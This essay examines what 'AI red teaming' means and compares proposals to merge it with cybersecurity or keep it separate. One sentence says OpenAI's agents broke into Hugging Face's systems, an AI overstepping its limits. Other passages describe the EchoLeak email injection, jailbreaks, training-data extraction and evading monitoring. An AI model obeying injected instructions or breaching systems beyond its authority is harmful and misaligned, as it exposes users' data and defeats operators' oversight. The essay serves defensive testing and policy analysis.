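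CSET thought the exercise was a good way to educate the public about the need for testing, but objected to the impression that red teaming an AI system mainly means prompting it. That impression leaves out security and the many AI systems that don't take instructions in ordinary language. CSET reports that even some of the organisers acknowledged that their use of "AI red-teaming" was ambiguous. It hoped that a future competition would let hackers attack the systems in ways other than prompting.

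The 2024 competition, Generative Red Team 2, improved the method but kept the prompts. All participants tested one model, using Inspect, an open-source program from the UK's AI Safety Institute. The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, which describes how the model and its safeguards should behave. A participant who got a bigoted answer, for example, had to show that the same input was statistically likely to produce bad answers again.

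This solved two problems from the previous year. Participants had a written standard to judge answers against, and a single lucky prompt no longer counted. But a team of judges had to spend the whole weekend reading the reports by hand. Checking a model against its model card also can't reveal a fault in a product's software, and if the card omits a risk, participants have no basis for reporting it.

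After talking to people at the event, CSET concluded that "AI red-teaming" had become common shorthand for testing models with prompts. People implicitly treated attacks on the software around a model as a different kind of evaluation. CSET considers both important and says neither can replace the other, because they assess different things and need different expertise and test environments.

### Khlaaf's objection

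Khlaaf had objected to the term before either competition. Her paper reappeared online in June 2026, but she wrote it in March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT was released. She was responding to the first studies of language models, not to recent practice.

A conventional red-team exercise tests how an organisation detects and responds to an attack, whereas researchers who "red-teamed" language models looked for harmful outputs and then updated the model. One critic argues that this work explores the harm a model might do but doesn't measure how ready the model is to resist hostile inputs. She suggests calling the work boundary testing or stress testing, the established names for trying extreme or unusual inputs to see how a system fails.

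She insists that the name matters, for two reasons. The right name leads people to existing methods for the job. The wrong name may suggest that a product has met an established standard when nobody did the rigorous work it requires, which could give people "a false sense of assurance and safety."

Khlaaf's claim that this work doesn't measure resistance was too broad a description of the field even when she made it. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had compared how often testers succeeded against several types of assistant in 2022, which is at least a rough measure of how well each one resists hostile inputs. The claim is less accurate now, because Google's researchers have developed new attacks against Gemini and measured how often they worked, which tests the readiness that Khlaaf said was missing.

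Her point about detection and response has held up better. A 5% attack success rate doesn't show whether anyone at the company would notice an attack or know what to do about it. Typing prompts into a chatbot doesn't test this, even if the tester tries thousands and scores every answer correctly. Google's testers and defenders do examine it in joint exercises, comparing their records afterwards.

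### Wrong scope, wrong testers and misdirected fixes

A misleading label could lead a company to test the wrong part of its product, hire people with the wrong skills, or send the findings to a team that can't fix them.

CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* uses a plausible analogy about a bank, rather than a real case, to show what can happen when a red team's scope is wrong. Testers who bring lockpicks can examine the building's locks, but the lockpicks would look suspicious if the testers were trying to talk their way past the staff. If their tools don't match the bank's actual priorities, the testers may miss its weaknesses and leave it with a false sense of security.

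The SEI has since run a wargame that gives some idea of how much a narrow test can miss. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) describe it in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*. In the scenario, drones guard a military base. One person supervises them through an AI agent, and another model recognises objects in the camera images. A defending team looked for weaknesses in the design, while an attacking team planned attacks with incomplete knowledge of it. Both teams used a systems engineering method that starts with the losses to be prevented, such as deaths or mission failure, and works back to the actions that could cause them.

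The attackers proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had anticipated ten, and ten at least partly succeeded. Many did not involve fooling an AI model, such as stringing thin wires across a flight path, jamming the radio, draining a battery or using mirrors to confuse the distance sensor. One attack succeeded because the drones automatically investigate anything ambiguous, so intruders could create a distraction and enter elsewhere. A tester who only sent prompts to the agent would probably have missed nearly all of these attacks.

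The exercise was a wargame about an invented system, so its numbers don't measure how often real attacks succeed. The teams couldn't determine by analysis whether patterned patches on the intruders' clothing would hide them from the cameras, and concluded that someone would have to test this in practice. The exercise does show that the system had serious weaknesses outside its AI models, but it doesn't show whether anyone has bought too narrow a test because of the words "red teaming".

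It's well documented that testers can lack the skills a test needs. Anthropic's crowdworkers may not have known enough chemistry to judge the answers they got, and a practitioner told Singh and colleagues that nobody knew how to test for normal users. Sinha and colleagues recommend that security teams consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological harm, and chemists or virologists about weapons. It's plausible that the shared label leads companies to choose testers without the right skills, especially when a buyer doesn't know which specialists to ask for, but these studies don't demonstrate it.

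Assigning fixes to the wrong team is the least documented of the three problems. A company could ask its security engineers to fix a model's dangerous advice to distressed users, although only the people who train the model can improve its answers. OpenAI lets staff transfer reports between its safety and security bounties, which suggests it expects some reports to arrive in the wrong place. It also shows that a company can correct such mistakes easily.

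The clearest documented failure to pass on a finding happened between companies. Nasr and colleagues found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same vulnerability, and Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. The ambiguity of "red teaming" played no obvious part. A simpler explanation is that AI researchers often aren't in the habit of reporting flaws to everyone affected. According to Adversa AI, only 8 of the 99 AI papers in the SEI's review mentioned responsible disclosure.

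### Red teaming by AI and tests of hacking ability

"AI red teaming" can also mean red teaming that an AI carries out. CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), a notice about an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a system that OpenAI built to find vulnerabilities in language models automatically. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, present an agent that does the same kind of work. They say human testers spend weeks assembling attacks and scoring methods, which leaves less time for examining the product. According to the paper's title, the agent would reduce those weeks to hours. Independent confirmation would be useful because the three researchers work for Dreadnode, a company that tests AI systems.

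Their agent looks for both security and safety flaws, so a reader who knows only that an AI did the testing can't tell which kind of test it was. The target in these examples is also an AI system, but it doesn't have to be. A retailer could use an AI agent to attack a website that contains no AI and truthfully call this AI red teaming.

People sometimes also use the label for tests of how well a model can hack. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models* describes a white paper in which the two organizations recommend evaluating a language model's cybersecurity skills with real and complex scenarios. "Evaluate" is a clearer word for these tests, because the model is the one attempting the attack.

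Confusing the two could lead someone to misread a result. If a company reports only "30% success in cyber red teaming," readers can't tell what was tested. The figure could mean that 30% of attacks on the email assistant succeeded in a security test, in which case the assistant is easy to attack and its developers need to protect it. It could also mean that a model completed 30% of the attacks in a test of hacking ability. That model is good at attacking other systems, so its developers may need to restrict who can use it.

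### The case for keeping a broad label

Some practitioners see the breadth as an advantage. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming*, a report on an industry panel, lists bias, harmful outputs, data leaks and the security of supporting infrastructure as parts of one discipline. One panellist, Gavin Klondike, called it "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it includes safety and ethics.

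Majumdar and colleagues likewise want a single framework with two levels, one for the model and one for the whole system throughout its development. They recommend teams with several kinds of expertise to examine how technical and social problems affect each other. Such a team could notice that a jailbreak also gives an attacker access to stored data, as in the Microsoft example, where a product sent an attacker its earlier prompts.

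A shared label can also help bring people together. In February 2024, Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop on red teaming generative AI, with panels on research, industry practice, and policy and law. *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2024) combines the panels' findings. The same people might have come to an event with a different title. Feffer and colleagues, among the label's harshest critics, still think red teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea".

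People don't use the term "AI red teaming" as broadly as defenders of the broad definition intend. In 2023 CSET wanted a shared definition that included both safety and security, but a year later it found that most people at DEF CON used the term to mean prompting. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the term as covering both, but it also defines red teaming as a "third-party" evaluation, which appears to exclude the internal teams at Microsoft and Google. With a definition this general, readers also can't be sure what happened in any particular exercise.

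A written scope would be more informative than the label alone. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Organisers should identify the product version, the threat model, the testers and their expertise, the time and access the testers had, and the level of risk the organisers considered acceptable. Afterwards, they should describe what the testers found, who can read the report, who is responsible for the fixes and how anyone will check that the fixes work.

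For the email assistant, a short version might read: "In June, four security testers spent two weeks trying to steal data from test mailboxes by sending them email. Three of their 600 emails caused a leak, and we have since blocked the route it took. We did not test how the assistant responds to users in distress." The hospital's security officer would learn that the company had tested for the risk that worried him, and the school counsellor that it hadn't tested for hers.

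This would work better than replacing "red teaming" with two more precise names. The counsellor could tell from the name "security red teaming" that the test wasn't for her, but the security officer couldn't tell from it whether the testers wrote their own attacks or reused old ones. Both kinds of test would count as security red teaming, yet the choice between them made a large difference in the US government's tests of Claude.

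A statement of what was tested helps only if it reaches the people who rely on it, and a company's marketing staff may shorten it to "red-teamed". Buyers can protect themselves by asking for details. A hospital's procurement form could have separate questions about attempts to steal data and about harmful answers, and require the supplier to say who did each test and what they found.

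## Whether the two practices should become one

A hospital can ask a supplier separately about stolen data and harmful answers without knowing who did the testing, but the supplier has to decide whether the same people should do both kinds of test, and whether they should do them in the same way. Some researchers want to merge AI red teaming into cybersecurity, and others want to keep the two apart. A third group would organise the tests around each product, and a fourth would widen both practices to include more people and more stages of a system's life.

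### Merging AI red teaming into cybersecurity

Sinha and colleagues want testers to treat AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming, not as a new profession. They argue that AI products usually have one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and that an attacker looks for the weakest point, whether in the model or the software. Because they regard imitating an adversary as the defining feature of red teaming, they conclude that a team that tests only the model, or only the software, isn't doing it properly.

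EchoLeak supports this reasoning, since the attack needed both a model that obeyed an email and software that loaded an image. But it shows only that someone has to test the model and the software together, not that cybersecurity should absorb AI red teaming. Two separate teams could run joint exercises, as Google's do.

Sinha and colleagues therefore add a practical argument. Cybersecurity already has rules of engagement, structured threat models, procedures for disclosing flaws and well-maintained toolkits, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. They expect that extending these to AI will be easier, faster and cheaper than starting again, though they give no figures. They also note that cyber red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

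The main objection is that this argument doesn't cover harm to benign users. The email assistant can give dangerous advice to someone in distress without any attacker having looked for its weakest point. The internet and cloud services are also poor precedents for this kind of harm, because they gave adversaries new targets and this harm involves no adversary.

Sinha and colleagues divide the risks of AI into conventional security risks, technical risks specific to AI, and "socio-technical" risks such as damage to a user's mental health, which they accept lie outside typical cybersecurity. If an engagement's goals include socio-technical risks, they advise the team to consult suitable experts and protect its own members from disturbing material. But a company that worries mainly about data theft could leave these risks out of the goals, follow the rest of the advice, and never test how its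 assistant treats a distressed user.

Much of cybersecurity's procedure is useful even without an attacker. People who test conversations with distressed users also need a written scope, a record of what they tried and someone responsible for the fix. A supporter of the merger could cite this overlap, but a separate safety team could borrow these procedures without joining the security team.

The merger works better for agents that act against their developers' intentions. Sinha and colleagues compare these agents to insider threats, such as employees who misuse legitimate access. Security teams already plan for insiders by restricting what each person can reach and watching for unusual activity. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues wrote that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk or showed misalignment only in artificial scenarios. That assessment became outdated the following summer,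 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but the comparison with insiders has become more useful.

### Keeping them apart

The case for keeping the two practices separate starts from the claim that flaws in AI differ in kind from flaws in ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues reject the conclusion but accept much of this premise. They say common software vulnerabilities usually come from an isolated mistake, such as a wrong access setting, and a small code change often fixes them. A model's failures are harder to predict and explain, and many have no known fix.

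Some researchers conclude that AI needs its own institutions. Sinha and colleagues cite Longpre and colleagues, who suggest separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and Bucknall and Trager, who suggest separate bounties with different rules. Sinha and colleagues also cite Julie Peterson, who, writing for the company TrojAI, worries that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a quickly changing field.

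Majumdar and colleagues also recommend disclosure centres, to which researchers would send reports on a standard form. A centre would tag each report and forward it to everyone who subscribes to those tags. For example, Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3" and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". This would suit AI because the same failure can affect several models, and several organisations may have to act on it.

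Such a centre could have warned Google about the training-data flaw that OpenAI had already fixed. It would also help someone who jailbreaks Copilot and doesn't know whether Microsoft or OpenAI is responsible.

However, some flaws involve both AI and ordinary software. EchoLeak's discoverers could have reported it to an AI centre because of the prompt injection, or to a conventional one because of the faults in handling links and images. If each centre dealt with only its own part, neither might see how serious the combination was. Supporters of separate centres can reply that the two could forward reports to each other, but this would require some of the coordination a single centre provides automatically.

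Sinha and colleagues instead argue that even if AI and software differ in kind, their vulnerabilities don't, because attackers make no such distinction. This doesn't follow, because two vulnerabilities can be equally useful to an attacker and still take different skills to fix.

Supporters of merging the two practices have a good answer to the claim that only AI has flaws nobody can fully fix. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design but too widely used to replace. In both cases, the industry blocks particular attacks where it can, makes others harder to carry out and relies on several layers of defence.

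Sinha and colleagues recommend longer disclosure periods and coordination with more organisations for AI flaws of this kind. This matters most for open models, because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Sinha and colleagues don't say how long a researcher should wait before publishing if no fix is likely.

This dispute is about the division between AI and ordinary software, not the one between safety and security. A centre that accepted every report about Llama 3.3 would receive reports of jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks of training data, so it would handle safety and security flaws together while keeping AI flaws separate from other software flaws.

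Some practitioners want to separate tests that involve attackers from tests of ordinary use. One practitioner Singh and colleagues interviewed disliked calling content testing red teaming because "it does cast our users as the adversary." Another said that red teamers don't act like normal users. If he is right, people trained to imitate attackers may write unconvincing messages when they play someone in distress, and their results may reveal little about how the assistant treats real users.

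Microsoft's red team plays both attackers and ordinary users, so the same people can at least attempt both roles. Nobody outside the company knows whether they play ordinary users as well as a specialist team would.

### Putting the product first

Wang and colleagues would organise testing around the product instead of the testers' profession. The same output can be acceptable in one product and harmful in another, so they want testers to decide in advance what counts as a violation of the product's own rules and how to measure it, and then look for violations. They would prioritise this over research on abstract social biases or ethical principles.

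They also want tests to resemble real threats. Someone who attacks a model through a company's service can't send suspicious requests forever, because the company may ban him or fix the weakness. Someone who has downloaded the model can usually remove its safeguards with a little extra training, so he doesn't need a clever prompt. Testing a voice assistant with synthetic speech would miss the effects of accents, background noise and interruptions.

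Wang and colleagues argue that a company can prevent much of the harm even if the model sometimes fails. It can look for patterns across whole conversations, ban people who repeatedly seek prohibited material and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. Red teams should then attack the monitoring too, by trying to complete a harmful task without anyone noticing.

These measures work best when the attacker is a user and a single harmful answer wouldn't be catastrophic. They would do less for the finance director, because the fraudster attacks her assistant by email and has no account to ban.

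The product-first approach is harder to apply to a model that thousands of developers use in their own products. The company that trains the model can't know whether a customer will build a maths tutor or a tool for novelists. A practitioner who trains models told Singh and colleagues that the people who know how to reduce harm are "super far upstream", while those with the power to do it are "pretty far downstream".

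Wang and colleagues reply that a model sold directly to developers is itself almost a product, so testers can judge it by similar rules. If the rules aren't public, testers can infer reasonable ones from the developer's stated goals or common industry practice. Testing the model is also worthwhile because one general weakness, such as a universal jailbreak, can affect many products. This reply is sensible, but it weakens their proposal, because rules that cover the many uses of a general-purpose model will look much like the general lists of harms they wanted to move away from.

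A product's rules can also be bad. Wang and colleagues note that a company may profit from an addictive AI even if it is unhealthy for some users. An assistant could follow its maker's rules perfectly and still harm those people. Wang and colleagues therefore advise testers to look for harms the rules don't mention. They also acknowledge that a policy-based test may miss risks to society as a whole, and that researchers studying those risks have to choose their own definition of harm. The stereotypes in Microsoft's test of an image generator are one such risk, since a product may have no rule about the overall pattern of its pictures.

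### Widening both practices

Majumdar and colleagues think testing should start before a product is finished, because some failures come from decisions made before anyone writes code. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. A red team would examine each stage, and testers would also probe the model directly. The team would include policy specialists, ethicists and people who know the field where the product will be used, because engineers alone may not notice a bad assumption.

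At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. It might also ask whether the email assistant needs access to the whole mailbox or only to the messages the director selects. At retirement, the team would check whether copies of her emails remain in backups.

Majumdar and colleagues want findings to pass between the two levels. If the company decides to sell the assistant to hospitals, the people testing the model should hear about it and try medical conversations. If those testers find a new weakness in the model, the company should reassess the risk to the whole system.

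Singh and colleagues would widen the practice to include the public. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public red teaming events. They object that the public usually tests systems companies have already built and has little influence over those still in development. Even expert consultants rarely learned what a company had done about the problems they found. Singh and colleagues want developers to account for how they respond.

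They also propose treating people's experiences of harm as evidence. They suggest judging a case by asking whether the person showed that they expected the system to be safe, for instance by using it as its rules allow, and whether the public would consider that expectation reasonable.

Singh and colleagues apply this idea to a case against Air Canada. Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother died, and the airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. That was wrong, and he didn't get the discount. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Because Moffatt had asked an ordinary question and received a polite answer, a security test that imitated an attacker would probably have missed the problem, as would a safety test that looked only for offensive or dangerous content. Someone who knew the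 airline's refund rules and asked what customers ask could have found it.

One objection to widening the tests is that it costs money and makes them less precise. Suppose the company can afford four testers for two weeks, which is eight weeks of work. If the testers divide that time equally among the seven stages, each stage gets just over a week, and no time is left for consulting the public. They would probably learn less about data theft than if they spent all eight weeks attacking the assistant.

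Majumdar and colleagues partly answer this objection. They say that companies don't have to address every risk a red team identifies, and that much of what people now call AI red teaming could be structured and automated, which would free some of the testers' time. Asking questions early can also save time. An afternoon's discussion might persuade the developers not to let the assistant send email, which would leave the testers fewer attacks to try. But this works only if someone sets priorities, since a team with seven stages to examine can easily examine all of them badly.

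Singh and colleagues acknowledge that public red teaming events may not meet security professionals' need to discover new kinds of failure, and value them more for teaching people about AI and learning what they consider harmful. A company therefore shouldn't count a public event as a security test, even if its report lists both under red teaming. Some participants had reservations too. One thought an event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, was too advanced for beginners, and a student at DEF CON worried that companies were using such events to harvest data.

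Majumdar and colleagues also admit that cybersecurity's methods may not transfer well to AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and their effects depend on social context. This is also a problem for Sinha and colleagues' claim that a merger would be cheaper, which assumes most of those methods will transfer.

### What the OWASP guides combine

Some practical guides already cover both kinds of work. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) has four parts: evaluating the model, testing how developers implemented it, assessing the infrastructure and analysing the system's behaviour while it runs. For the email assistant, testers might check whether the model gives dangerous advice, whether the application loads outside images, whether the servers are secure, and what the assistant does over a long session.

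According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter that summarises the guide, it still presents security from the operator's perspective, and safety and trust from the users'. The guide also recommends that testers consider both the adversary and the person affected. A team that follows this advice should remember distressed users, whom a purely adversarial test would miss. But the categories overlap. The theft of a mailbox, for example, is a security failure for the operator that also harms the user.

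OWASP also has a newer eight-phase manual that covers security, safety and robustness. A team could follow it and still spend nine days on prompt injection and one on harmful advice.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional application testing. For example, a server that connects a model to its tools may be vulnerable to SQL injection or server-side request forgery, like any other software. This recommendation is close to what Sinha and colleagues want, but it leaves AI red teaming and application testing as separate activities whose results someone has to bring together.

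The same guidance tells testers to decide in advance which layers to cover and to report the threats they didn't test for as findings. A team that used a combined guide but had no time to test for harmful advice would have to say so.

### Sharing a name, a team or a method

Much of this disagreement comes from treating whether the two practices should share a name, a team or a method as one decision, when each can be decided separately. Google has separate teams for security and content testing, but they exchange findings. Microsoft's testers use different techniques for different jobs, though they all belong to one team. Two teams could also record their findings on the same form without working together.

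The name matters less if each report states what the testers did. If reports called both practices branches of cyber red teaming, readers would reasonably assume that every test involved an attacker. Harm to benign users would then either be reported under a misleading name or go untested.

Whether security and safety red teaming should share a team depends on the product. A single team makes most sense for an agent that reads private data and can run code, because a jailbreak there can lead to theft. An image generator with no access to private data has fewer ways for a jailbreak to cause a security breach, and its makers may gain more from specialists in stereotypes and child protection. A small company may have to use one team for both.

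Security and safety testers can follow the same procedures for scope, records and fixes, and even use the same artificial mailboxes, but they can't share every part of their method. A security tester should keep changing the malicious email until it works, as a real fraudster would. If a safety tester did the same with messages from distressed users, she would find failures worth fixing but wouldn't learn how common they are. To learn that, she needs a representative set of messages, chosen before she sees any of the model's answers.

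The two practices should not share a score, even if they share everything else. Wang and colleagues point out that a team that tries one jailbreak that works and then stops will report a failure rate of 100%, while a team that also tries 99 that fail will report 1% for the same model. Averaging either figure with the failure rate for distressed users would produce a number that doesn't measure either risk.

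A single red team could work with separate disclosure centres. It could test an AI assistant for both theft and harmful advice, then report flaws in the model to an AI centre and flaws in the software to a conventional one. Sinha and colleagues could therefore be right that the testers should work together, even if Longpre and colleagues are right that AI flaws need a separate disclosure centre.
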